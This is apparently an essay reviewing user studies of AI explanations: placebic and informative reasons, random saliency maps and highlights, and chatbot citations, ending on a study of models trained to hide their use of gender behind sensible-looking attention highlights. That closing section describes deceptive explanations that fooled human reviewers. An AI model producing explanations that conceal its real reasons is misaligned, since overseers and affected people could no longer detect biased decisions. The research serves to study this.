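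For example, the bank could show an officer ten rejection letters that name debts as the reason, and then an application with heavy debts and a typical postcode. If she believes the letters, she will predict a rejection. But the model hardly uses debts, so it approves the application, and her wrong prediction shows that the letters misled her. An officer who had read ten random letters might do better, since she would have no firm theory of how the model decides. The score doesn't depend on whether the applicant would repay the loan, so the test measures understanding of the model separately from success at the task.

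The test needs to be designed so that the officer can't copy the answer from the explanation for the test case, as they could if it began "We rejected your application". Lukassen and colleagues asked judges to guess the size of the error and called this forward simulation, but the judges could already see the model's output, so the task is closer to what Rong and colleagues call failure prediction. The counterfactual test that Lukassen and colleagues ran is closer to the usual meaning of forward simulation. The judges predicted whether the forecast would go up, go down or stay about the same after changes to three inputs. They were right 53.3% of the time with the attributions alone and 57.9% when they also had the written explanation, a difference that chance could explain.

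Rong and colleagues found mixed results in the human studies they collected. In one study, saliency maps improved understanding. In another, by Hase and Bansal, only a method called LIME helped, and only on data in tables. Sixt and colleagues found that none of the explanations they tried helped more than showing example images from each category. People's own sense of understanding is a poor substitute for these tests, because explanations often raise it and it drops when researchers ask people to apply what they think they know.

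### Whether there was anything to gain

If a real explanation does no better than a placebo, people may have ignored useful content, or the explanation may have contained none. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to distinguish these cases by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker could have done with the same information.

This ideal agent knows how often each combination of evidence and outcome occurs and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants would repay. With no information about individuals, the agent approves everyone and is right 80 times. If it is right 86 times with the application forms, then 6 more correct decisions is the most anyone could gain from the forms, with or without an explanation. If that gain were close to zero, there would be little point in testing explanations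 on this task.

They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an agent who already has the inputs and the prediction. In their notation, R is the ideal agent's expected score, X the inputs, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation method computes Z from X and Ŷ, so Z can't contain any evidence about the applicant that isn't already in X and Ŷ. An explanation can help real people only because they don't extract everything from the form themselves. It may point an officer to an entry she would have skipped or save her a calculation.

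Guo and colleagues measure what an explanation contains by giving the ideal agent only the explanation and seeing how much better it decides than when it knows nothing about the individual. They then give the agent the decisions people made without the explanation, and see how much better it does when the explanation is added. Finally, they compare both figures with how much the explanation improved people's decisions in the experiment.

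They applied this to an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of 7 to 13. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, with a range of 3 to 10. Without the random highlights, the whole 10-point gain would have been credited to the model's reasons, when most of it may have come from something else, perhaps closer reading. The real highlights did contain usable information, so people probably left some of it unused. In a second study, where people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, accuracy barely changed. The explanations in that study added almost nothing to what people could already work out, so the result doesn't show that people failed to notice good explanations.

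For long texts and images, the ideal agent could memorise every case, so Guo and colleagues have to group similar cases first, and the results depend partly on the grouping. The benchmark also measures information about the right answer, not about the model's reasons, so the bank's false letter about debts might score well if people with heavy debts often default.

### Believing that an AI is helping

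A different placebo effect comes from believing that an AI is in use. In experiments on this effect, researchers describe an AI system to participants, but there is no working system.

Kosch and colleagues had people solve word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI was adjusting the difficulty, either to their mistakes or to stress detected through their webcam. In the first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, those who believed in the mistake-based system expected to do better than the control group and afterwards rated their performance higher, but both groups solved 71% of the puzzles. In the second, 75 people worked both with and without the imaginary webcam system. They expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with it and 21 without it, but solved 61% either way. For this experiment, the researchers also estimated that no difference was 7.7 times as likely as a difference.

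People's belief that an AI will help them is hard to remove. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told 33 of 64 people that an AI would worsen their performance on a letter-recognition task and increase their stress. These people still expected to do better with it, as did those who had heard a positive description, and an online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description didn't lower expectations. In the laboratory, people also took in information somewhat faster when they thought the AI was on, so the belief may affect more than what they report.

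von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, got the more usual result with 28 students and an ordinary computer mouse. The students expected to do better when they thought AI was assisting the mouse, but their speed, errors, workload and ratings of usability did not change significantly. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one.

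This effect can distort a study of explanations if only one group hears about the AI's abilities. Suppose the officers who get real explanations also read that "advanced machine learning" screened the application, while the others read only "the system recommends rejection". Any extra trust in the first group could come from the description. Giving the second group an empty explanation would not correct for this unless it came with the same description of the AI.

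## Do empty explanations from a machine earn as much trust as informative ones?

Eiband and colleagues adapted the copier experiment to a phone app. They believed theirs was the first user study of placebic explanations from an intelligent system. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. She disliked salad and wanted to avoid it unless doing so would affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

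Ten people used the app without explanations. Ten others saw placebic explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw informative ones, which described how the algorithm turned age, weight and height into calorie and nutrition targets and showed how certain the system was about a recommendation. Everyone then rated a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

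| | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusts the algorithm and its recommendations (median)** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Finds the app and its algorithm trustworthy (median)** | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Explanations made the algorithm more understandable (median)** | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Chose the salad** | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebic and informative groups had the same median on four of the five statements about trust. They differed on the most direct statement, about trusting the algorithm and its recommendations. Its average rating was 2.9 with no explanation, 4.2 with the placebic text and 4.6 with the informative text, so most of the increase came without any information about the algorithm. Eight of the ten people who read the placebic text agreed that it had made the algorithm more understandable.

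Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues describe these results but don't test them statistically. If explanations had no effect on meal choice, a gap as wide as 0 versus 4 would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. The 4-to-4 tie is even less informative, since the data are compatible with a true difference of 40 percentage points in either direction.

The wording is a bigger problem. The placebic text at lunch said that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason given is empty, but the sentence also promises the best result, and the group without explanations didn't see that promise. It mattered because the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would hurt her diet, and the text said salad would work best. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best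 possible result for her, so they may have responded to the promise and ignored the empty reason.

The informative text contained the same promise but also stated how certain the system was. The four people in that group who chose the salad gave this certainty as their reason, so the two groups may have arrived at the same number for different reasons. To isolate the effect of content, the study would have needed to show the promise to all three groups, and the certainty to either all or none of them.

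The app also had no working recommender. The researchers had scripted the meals in advance, so the informative text described calculations that never took place. It gave people more information than the placebic text did, but it was no more faithful.

### A recommender that worked

Ooge, Kato and Verbert used a real system in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*. Their 37 participants, aged 13 to 18, solved problems on a mathematics website called Wiski, which recommended three new exercises after each one they finished. Twelve students saw an informative explanation, with a statement that the exercise matched their level, an estimate of how many attempts they would need, and a chart of how many attempts similar students had needed. Another twelve read that Wiski recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The other 13 saw the recommendation without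 an explanation.

After five exercises, the students answered 19 questions. Those given the informative explanation had significantly higher combined trust scores than those given the placebo (p = .013). A student picked at random from the informative group had a 77% chance of scoring higher than one picked from the placebo group. But on a single question directly about trust in Wiski's recommendations, the informative group's ratings were no higher than the placebo group's, and if anything slightly lower.

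The combined score may explain part of this disagreement. It averages three things: students' beliefs about the site's competence, goodwill and integrity, their intention to return, and how transparent they found it. An informative explanation should raise perceived transparency almost by definition, and perceived transparency was only weakly related to the students' answers to the direct question. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the informative group also rated the site as more competent than the placebo group did (p = .023).

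The placebo explanation did not significantly raise trust on any measure compared with no explanation. The group that saw it gave the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. Eiband and colleagues had suggested that a new app could show placebic explanations until it had enough data for real ones. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because it may make the platform seem less honest. Both studies had only about a dozen people per group, so the evidence for either recommendation is weak.

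Students who saw the placebo explanation accepted more recommendations than those who saw no explanation (p = .039), even though they reported no more trust. Those without an explanation more often went back to the full list and chose an exercise themselves. The stakes were low, as with the small favour at the copier, because a badly chosen exercise wastes only a few minutes.

Ooge and colleagues conclude that most of the placebo group noticed that the explanation was empty. One student complained that Wiski "just says calculated by the algorithm". Others were content, including one who trusted the algorithm because the site said the algorithm had made the recommendation. Two students in the group without explanations thought they had received one. The study doesn't show whether the students who noticed were the ones who accepted more recommendations, so it's unclear whether an empty explanation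 still persuades people who recognise that it's empty.

### Satisfaction and learning

A more demanding test removes the explanations and checks what people have learned. Shymanski and colleagues did this with Social Security, the American state pension, which pays more per month to people who claim it later. They recruited 189 people online and gave them ten practice scenarios, each describing the age, expected lifespan, benefit level and marital status of one or two imaginary people. Participants chose when each person should claim, then saw the best age and the size of their error.

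A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third read a placebic (empty) explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest read a reason they could apply to other cases, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then completed ten test scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

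| | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| **Average error in practice, in years** | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| **Average error in the test, in years** | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In the test, the answers of people who had read informative explanations were about half a year closer to the best age than those of people who had read placebic ones (p = .0025). Their advantage over the group without explanations was smaller and not quite significant (p = .073), although they earned significantly larger bonuses than that group. Placebic explanations had no measurable effect on learning, and an equivalence test put the test error of the people who read them within half a year of the error without explanations.

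Ratings of the AI agent did not show this difference. The placebic and informative groups were about equally satisfied with it, and the result just passed an equivalence test with a limit of half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .048). Shymanski and colleagues take this as evidence that satisfaction surveys can't identify a good explanation. But two of the three statements behind the score concern enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and only one mentions explanations, which weakens this evidence.

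Participants also rated three other statements about whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios and solve later ones. The informative group gave somewhat higher ratings, but the difference was neither significant (p = .091) nor small enough to pass the equivalence test. Some people may therefore have recognised that the informative text was more useful, and a survey with better questions might have detected this.

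People's ratings were more closely related to their own performance. Those with smaller test errors rated the practice section higher (a correlation of −0.39 between error and rating), and also the explanations (−0.32). People who did well may have credited the explanations for it, even when the explanations were empty.

The same team ran a similar study with chess puzzles, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Online workers solved up to ten practice puzzles about two tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (trapping a piece in front of a more valuable one). After a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the best move. Some workers got only the recommendation. Others also read either a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," or an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

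The workers then tried five more puzzles without help. Those who had read informative explanations scored significantly better than those who had read placebic ones (p = .024), averaging 0.129 against 0.102 on a measure that rewarded speed and few moves. The group without explanations scored 0.110, which did not differ significantly from the informative group. The placebic group had done better than the group without explanations during practice, but this advantage disappeared in the test, perhaps because the placebic explanations had encouraged people to follow the agent without teaching them anything about chess.

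The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. They removed about the same share from each group, so the exclusions probably didn't cause the difference in scores, but the result applies only to people who made a serious attempt.

Neither study supports the team's claim that almost any explanation satisfies users more than none. In the chess study, satisfaction with the agent did not differ significantly among the three groups, though the workers who got no explanation tended to be the most satisfied. The researchers suspect the interface annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared. In the Social Security study, placebic explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice section either.

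In both experiments, the system's answer was correct by definition, so learning how it chose a pension age or a chess move was the same as learning to do the task. The results show that people need explanations with content to learn, but they can't show whether people would learn a model's real reasons if those led to wrong answers.

### When the source or the reader matters

People may trust an empty explanation more if they think a human is behind it. Liu (2021), in *In AI We Trust?*, had 491 people use a website that supposedly ran an AI system for detecting fake news or assessing personality. Some read that the system followed rules written by people, others that it had learned its rules from data. They saw either no explanation, an empty ("placebic") one or a real one. People felt less of a human presence behind the system with learned rules, which made them more uncertain and less trusting.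 Explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust, but in different ways for the two kinds of system.

According to Shymanski and colleagues, Liu found that placebic explanations helped only when people attributed them to a human. They describe a similar pattern in a 384-participant study of comment moderation on a news website, where placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. Real explanations reduced suspicion of political motives for deleting comments, but only when the moderator was an AI. People may give another person the benefit of the doubt when the reason is empty but expect a machine to give a real one. If so, the copier result would apply poorly to software.

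The reader's personality may matter as well. Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, showed 225 people blurred photographs of objects with labels that supposedly came from an AI classifier. One group saw only a label, such as "This is a trophy." A second group also read that it was a trophy "because it looks like a trophy", and a third group read that it had a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. Each person rated how much they agreed with 60 labels, 12 of which were wrong.

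People who scored high on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset, agreed more when the label came without an explanation. So did people who were less comfortable with everyday technology. The placebic and meaningful explanations had similar effects on these people, which suggests they were reacting to the extra text more than to its content. For people low in neuroticism, the type of explanation made no difference. Conscientiousness didn't matter significantly either.

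Pias and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations for users who are high in neuroticism and uncomfortable with technology. This goes too far, because their analysis combines agreement with right labels and agreement with wrong ones. If explanations made anxious users more careful about the 12 wrong labels, lower agreement with those labels would be a benefit. The researchers built the meaningful explanations, including those for wrong labels, from the most frequent answers 60 volunteers gave when asked what helped them identify the blurred objects. These explanations were therefore plausible by design, and there was no classifier whose reasoning they could represent faithfully.

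Shymanski and colleagues cite this study as evidence that placebic explanations strongly improve agreement with an AI, but Pias and colleagues don't report that. Shymanski and colleagues' brief summaries of the other two studies may be similarly imprecise, so the idea that empty reasons work only when a human gives them needs more support.

### An empty reason in an emergency

Most of these tasks involved little risk. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues simulated a riskier one in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. Participants followed a guide robot through a virtual office to a meeting room, and the robot took a pointless figure-of-eight route. Then an alarm went off and a countdown began. A crowd ran towards an exit on the left, while the robot pointed to one on the right.

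The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to four versions of the robot's message and excluded two participants from the analysis because of technical problems. They took the figure for a silent robot from an earlier experiment in the same virtual office.

| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| **None (earlier experiment)** | 12% |
| **A request to follow, with no reason** | 22% |
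| **"because I am a robot"** | 25% |
| **"because I am an emergency robot"** | 32% |
| **"because I know the closest exit"** | 44% |

Nayyar and colleagues conclude that even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow a robot. They note that the placebic message, which gave an empty reason, doubled the share of people who followed it from 12% to 25%. But most of that increase also occurred with the bare request. The empty reason added only 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points, and the placebic message did not differ significantly from any of the others, as the researchers acknowledge at the end of their paper.

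The informative reason doubled the share of people who followed the robot compared with the bare request, a significant difference (p = .018). Compared with the placebic message, it raised the share by 19 percentage points, a little over two standard errors if people are divided into those who followed the robot and those who didn't. The study's own test, which also separated people who followed the crowd from those who did neither, found no significant difference between these two messages. Still, content seems to have mattered more here than at the copier or in the nutrition app. This fits the idea that people listen more closely when more is at stake, but the study can't confirm it because it simulated a single emergency and had no low-risk version for comparison.

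In a second experiment, a longer explanation didn't persuade more people. The robot either gave the short reason about the closest exit or explained at length that it knew where the emergency was and could use its camera to find an unblocked exit. The long version persuaded 39% of people and the short one 42%, and people who got the long version took about seven seconds longer to leave.

The most persuasive explanation was also misleading. The robot claimed to know the closest exit, but both exits were equally far away, so the claim was no reason to prefer its direction. Participants could not check this before they chose. Nayyar and colleagues treat the message as the informative condition, and it did make a specific and relevant claim, but people who responded to its content were no safer for doing so.

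### Different answers for different outcomes

Whether an empty explanation does as well as an informative one depends on what researchers measure.

| Outcome | Placebic compared with none | Informative compared with placebic |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction** | No significant gain (pensions, chess) | No significant gain (pensions, chess) |
| **Trust** | Higher in the nutrition app, no significant gain in mathematics | Similar in the nutrition app, higher on one of two measures in mathematics |
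| **Agreement** | Higher in mathematics, no clear gain with the robot, lower for some people with blurred images | Equal for the salad, probably higher with the robot |
| **Learning** | No significant gain (pensions, chess) | Better (pensions, chess) |

Satisfaction surveys seem to underrate good explanations as well as overrate bad ones, which is the usual complaint about them. In these experiments, even the good explanations did not significantly raise satisfaction, although users learned from them.

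The evidence on trust is the thinnest. The claim that empty explanations earn as much trust as informative ones rests mainly on 20 people in the nutrition study, 10 of whom read each kind of text. Results from the mathematics study, which had only a few more participants, partly point the other way. An experiment with several hundred people per group, the same promises in every condition and a working system could answer the question and wouldn't be hard to run.

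Agreement is easier to observe, but it doesn't show why people accepted a recommendation. The reason may have convinced them, the text may have drawn their attention to the recommendation, or refusing may have taken more effort. Wiski's students had to go back to a list to choose their own exercise, and an empty sentence may have been enough to make them accept the recommended one instead.

Tests of learning separate empty explanations from informative ones most clearly, because people can't do well on them without the explanation's content. A rejected loan applicant might be equally satisfied with a letter saying she didn't meet the bank's criteria and one saying she was rejected because of her postcode. But only the second letter would help her predict which of two other applicants the bank would approve.

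## Do users notice when highlights, heat maps or citations are random?

Random explanations should be easier to catch than empty ones because they point to something specific. If a system estimates a woman's age and its heat map highlights the wallpaper behind her, a viewer can find that strange without knowing anything about neural networks. Yet in experiments, random or meaningless highlights lowered people's opinion of the system only some of the time. In other cases they made little measurable difference, or even led people to follow the system more often than they did without an explanation.

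### Heat maps that miss the face

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online workers to each guess the ages of people in ten photographs. In most conditions the workers saw a neural network's estimate before guessing, and some also saw a saliency map with a short guide to reading it.

The estimates always came from the same network, but the maps came from three sources. The "strong" maps showed what that network had used, mostly the eyes, lines on the face, and the nose and mouth. The "spurious" maps came from a second network trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so these maps often marked the background as well as the face. A program made the "random" maps by picking a spot near the edge of the picture and scattering blobs of heat around it. These maps were not fully random because they stayed off the face,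 which should have made them easier to spot.

Afterwards the workers rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were. On average, they gave the strong maps 5.37 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Chu and colleagues stress how small these differences are, but with about 83 people per group, they are probably not all due to chance. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between strong and random maps would be nearly three standard errors. The question may also have hidden part of the workers' reaction by asking about two things at once, since a red patch on a wall can be easy to understand but still unreasonable.

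The researchers measured trust by how far each guess was from the network's estimate, a measure closer to what other researchers call reliance. A positive number in the table means that people who saw a map guessed further from the network's estimate than people who saw only the estimate.

| Map | Change in distance, in years | Plausible range (95%) | Average error of the guesses, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
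| **None** | – | – | 8.4 |
| **Strong** | −0.4 | −1.1 to 0.4 | 8.0 |
| **Spurious** | +0.5 | −0.4 to 1.2 | 8.5 |
| **Random** | +0.5 | −0.3 to 1.5 | 8.7 |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and Chu and colleagues conclude that faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust. But the results are consistent with anything from no reaction to a fairly large one, so they don't show that the maps' quality didn't matter. The range for random maps extends to 1.5 years, about 40% of the 3.7-year baseline in the researchers' analysis. The estimates for strong and random maps are 0.9 years apart, which is roughly two standard errors, judging by the widths of the ranges. That difference would be borderline on its own and is not significant once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

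Some people clearly noticed problems with the maps but still used the system's age estimates. One worker who had seen random maps wrote that the system did a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Comments on the spurious maps included "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Using the estimates was quite sensible, because people who guessed alone were off by 10.0 years on average and the network's estimate helped. Adding even the strong maps didn't significantly improve on the estimate alone, so someone could rate a map poorly and still use the estimate.

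### Random words in offensive tweets

Papenmeier and colleagues varied the quality of both the model and the explanation. Each participant sorted 15 tweets into offensive and not offensive, then sorted them again with a classifier's prediction beside each one. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time (the team made the last one by reversing the labels in its training data). Each prediction came with highlights on the four words that influenced it most, highlights on four random words, or no highlights. The 286 valid participants were split across these nine conditions, with about 32 in each. The table gives the average trust score for each condition on a 19-item questionnaire.

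| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **97%** | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| **76%** | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| **3%** | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Random highlights lowered trust more than faithful ones only for the classifier of medium accuracy. Trust was 0.4 points lower with random highlights, a large difference given the standard deviation of 0.5, and people also felt they understood this classifier much less well (2.9 out of 5, against 3.8 with faithful highlights). For the best classifier, random and faithful highlights both lowered trust by 0.3 points compared with no highlights.

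Papenmeier and colleagues explain this with "expectation mismatch", an idea from earlier work that trust falls when a system does something the user didn't expect. The medium classifier got three or four of the 15 tweets wrong, which may have made people more alert. Faithful highlights gave some clue to why it had made those mistakes, while random ones added a second surprise. The best classifier made about one mistake, so people had less reason to look closely at its highlights. Both faithful and random highlights may still have surprised them, because even the faithful ones reflected statistical patterns rather than human reasoning. People trusted the worst classifier so little to begin with that bad highlights could hardly reduce their trust.

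The highlights themselves may also have differed. To check their fidelity, the team used a sufficiency test, which ran the classifier on only the four highlighted words and counted how often its verdict matched the one for the full tweet. With faithful highlights, the verdicts matched at least 97% of the time. With random highlights, the best classifier's verdicts still matched 74% of the time, although half of the tweets were offensive and random guessing would have matched 50% of the time.

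Random words do this well because tweets are short. Four random highlights in a tweet of 14 or 15 words will include any given word about 28% of the time. If a single word determined the verdict on each tweet, and the classifier guessed at random when that word was missing, it would repeat its verdict in 28% of cases plus half of the remaining 72%, or 64%. The actual figure was higher, perhaps because many tweets contain more than one word that points to the verdict. A participant who found the random highlights acceptable was therefore often looking at words that did point to the verdict.

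In the tweets that participants saw, the random highlights had an average fidelity of 74% for both the best and worst classifiers, but 64% for the medium one. This lower fidelity may be part of the reason trust fell at medium accuracy. This explanation fits the gaps between faithful and random highlights in the trust table about as well as expectation mismatch does.

The team also looked at behaviour, by counting how often people changed their first answer to match the classifier.

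| | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **97% accuracy: accepted a correct verdict** | 32% | 19% | 26% |
| **97% accuracy: followed a wrong verdict** | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| **76% accuracy: accepted a correct verdict** | 27% | 19% | 33% |
| **76% accuracy: followed a wrong verdict** | 12% | 13% | 11% |

At 97% accuracy, people reported the same trust with both kinds of highlights but followed the classifier less when the highlights were random. Each person saw only one wrong verdict from this classifier, so the acceptance rates of 36% and 17% for wrong verdicts represent about 11 and 5 people, a difference that chance could produce. The results for correct verdicts are more convincing, because random highlights reduced acceptance at both levels of accuracy.

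People followed the best classifier's mistakes most often when the highlights were faithful, and significantly more often than when they saw no highlights. The faithful highlights correctly showed which words had produced a wrong verdict, but people apparently took them as evidence that the verdict was right.

The same team later tested the question in a larger experiment with 959 participants, *It's Complicated* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022). The effect of explanations on trust again depended on the classifier's accuracy, and the trust participants reported again differed from how they behaved. The mismatch found in 2019 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in that study's small groups.

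### Patches of fur and background

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found the clearest negative reaction to meaningless highlights, on a very easy task. They showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a supposed classifier, which was right either 95% or 70% of the time. A third of the students saw no highlights, a third saw red boxes around ears, eyes, snouts and paws, and a third saw boxes around background or indistinct patches of fur.

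The students then saw 50 new pictures and predicted whether the system would label each one correctly. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups. When the researchers asked them to estimate the system's accuracy, they also gave lower figures than the students who had seen no boxes. Students who had seen meaningful boxes did not give higher figures than those who had seen none.

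Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could have judged the system by its mistakes alone, but the boxes still influenced them. This may have been good judgment for the new pictures, because a system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could easily fail on a dog indoors, however well it has done so far.

The researchers drew these boxes by hand, so they weren't random, and there was no classifier for them to be unfaithful to. They tested the boxes on 14 other people and revised or dropped any that didn't come across as clearly good or clearly bad. Truly random highlights would be a mixture, and some would land on a snout by luck. Nourani and colleagues point out that a model may actually rely on a patch of grass, so a meaningless explanation can be accurate.

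### Hotel reviews that nobody can judge

People reacted very differently in the hotel-review experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), whose data Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Without help, people correctly judged whether a review was genuine or fake 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time.

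People agreed with the model's verdict 78.7% of the time when a heat map highlighted the ten words that most influenced the verdict, and 73.4% of the time when it highlighted randomly chosen words. Even the random map led to significantly more agreement than showing the verdict alone, the opposite of what happened with the cats and dogs.

People's responses to real and random maps differed by about five percentage points. Lai and Tan report a p-value below 0.001 and take the difference as a sign that people got something useful from the real map beyond a placebo effect. The p-value is probably too low, because it is about what one would get by treating all 1,600 judgments per condition as independent, when 80 people made 20 each.

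Random highlights passed here because most people don't know what a fake review looks like, whereas they do know that an offensive tweet probably contains an offensive word. The model's real clues were also unintuitive. One participant noticed from a training example that "my" and "I" were signs of a fake, but someone who hadn't noticed this would find a highlighted "my" about as odd as a highlighted "the".

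Participants also followed the model more when they read that it was about 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy, even though random guessing would be just as accurate. This effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

### Citations to unrelated pages

Chatbots often cite sources, and readers may assume the answer came from them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers, and users saw a web address only when they moved the mouse over a number. Some people got addresses relevant to the answer, while others got addresses drawn at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

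Even the relevant citations were not faithful, because ChatGPT hadn't used the cited pages to write its answers. The researchers ran each finished answer through a search engine and attached the top results, which may well have supported the answer.

Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, and only 0.13 points higher than with no citations. The standard error of that 0.13 is roughly 0.1, so random citations may not have raised trust at all. The data therefore give little support to Ding and colleagues' claim that citations increased trust even when they were random.

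The 0.27-point drop for random citations is just as doubtful. Relevant and random citations look identical until someone hovers over them, and people did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%). To explain the whole drop, each check would have to have lowered the rating by about 2.7 points. But the answers whose random citations people checked still averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. The supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports no significant drop after a check, so there is little sign that finding one bad citation made people suspicious of later answers. Much of the 0.27-point drop probably reflects chance differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis overstates the significance of these differences because it treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

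When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations, which had an average trust rating of 7.73. They may have seen that the address was irrelevant and disregarded the citation. However, people tended to check answers that they trusted less, so they may have doubted these answers before checking.

Most people who saw citations had no chance to notice if they were random, because 114 of the 197 didn't hover over a single one in ten questions. People were more likely to check at least once with five citations (59 of 101) than with one (24 of 96).

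### What makes randomness visible

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can only suggest why the results conflict.

| | Could people do the task themselves? | Could they see the system's mistakes? | Did the bad explanations look odd? | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nourani and colleagues** | Easily | Yes | Yes, by design | Lower perceived accuracy |
| **Papenmeier and colleagues** | Mostly | Mostly | Often | Lower trust at 76% accuracy, less advice accepted |
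| **Chu and colleagues** | Roughly | Only large ones | Yes | Lower ratings of the maps, no significant change in reliance |
| **Lai and Tan** | No | No | Hardly more than the real ones | More agreement than with no map, less than with a real one |
| **Ding and colleagues** | Depends on the question | Sometimes | Only after a check | Slightly lower trust, perhaps by chance |

Familiarity with the task seems to help users most. People who know what a good reason would look like can notice when the one they get doesn't fit. When Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues gave 162 people a task that was hard to assess, potentially misleading explanations increased both their trust in an unreliable system and their agreement with it. Those explanations weren't random, but the finding is consistent with the hotel-review result.

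The evidence that visible mistakes make people scrutinise explanations is weaker. It comes mainly from the drop in trust at 76% accuracy in the tweet experiment, but worse highlights could also explain that drop. Nourani and colleagues found no sign that meaningless boxes did more damage at 70% accuracy than at 95%, but with ten students per condition they could easily have missed a difference.

People notice explanations that clash with common sense, but they may not act on what they notice. The age-guessing maps clashed with common sense as badly as the boxes around background did, yet they had no significant effect on reliance. However, the two experiments measured different things. Nourani and colleagues asked people what they thought of the system and had them rate the highlights after every picture. Chu and colleagues measured how closely people followed an estimate that was helping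 them, and asked about the maps only at the end. Their participants spent about six seconds on each photograph. People who think less of a system because of an odd explanation may still follow its advice when they have no better source.

Each person in these experiments saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody was asked to pick out the random ones from a mixed set. Someone who sees random highlights on every tweet may conclude that highlights in such software normally look like this.

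In all these studies, people could notice only that an explanation looked odd, and a random highlight looks fine when it lands on a swear word. Papenmeier and colleagues say that their study leaves open whether people would accept highlights that make sense to them but misrepresent the model.

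## Can an explanation that hides a model's real reasons pass as honest?

To test whether people accept sensible highlights that misrepresent a model, researchers need to know the model's real reasons and have a way to hide them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did this with models that read a short biography and predict whether its subject is a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue. The models were right about 96% of the time when they could see words like "Ms." and "he", and about 93% when they couldn't.

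The highlights came from attention weights, which set how much each word counts when the model combines the words of a text. The ordinary model put much of this weight on gender words. The team trained a second model with a penalty for doing so, and its highlights fell on words like "medicine" instead. This model was just as accurate. It still used gender, because information about gender had spread to neighbouring words before the weights were applied. A third model, built with an earlier method, also used gender without highlighting it, but it usually put all its weight on a single uninformative word.

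Three graduate students looked at 50 biographies from each model. For each prediction, they said whether they suspected gender had influenced it. After each set, they rated whether the highlights captured what drove the model's predictions.

| | Ordinary highlights | Sensible words, gender hidden | One uninformative word, gender hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictions where people suspected gender** | 66% | 0% | 0% |
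| **Highlights capture what drives the model (1 to 4)** | 3.00 | 2.67 | 1.00 |

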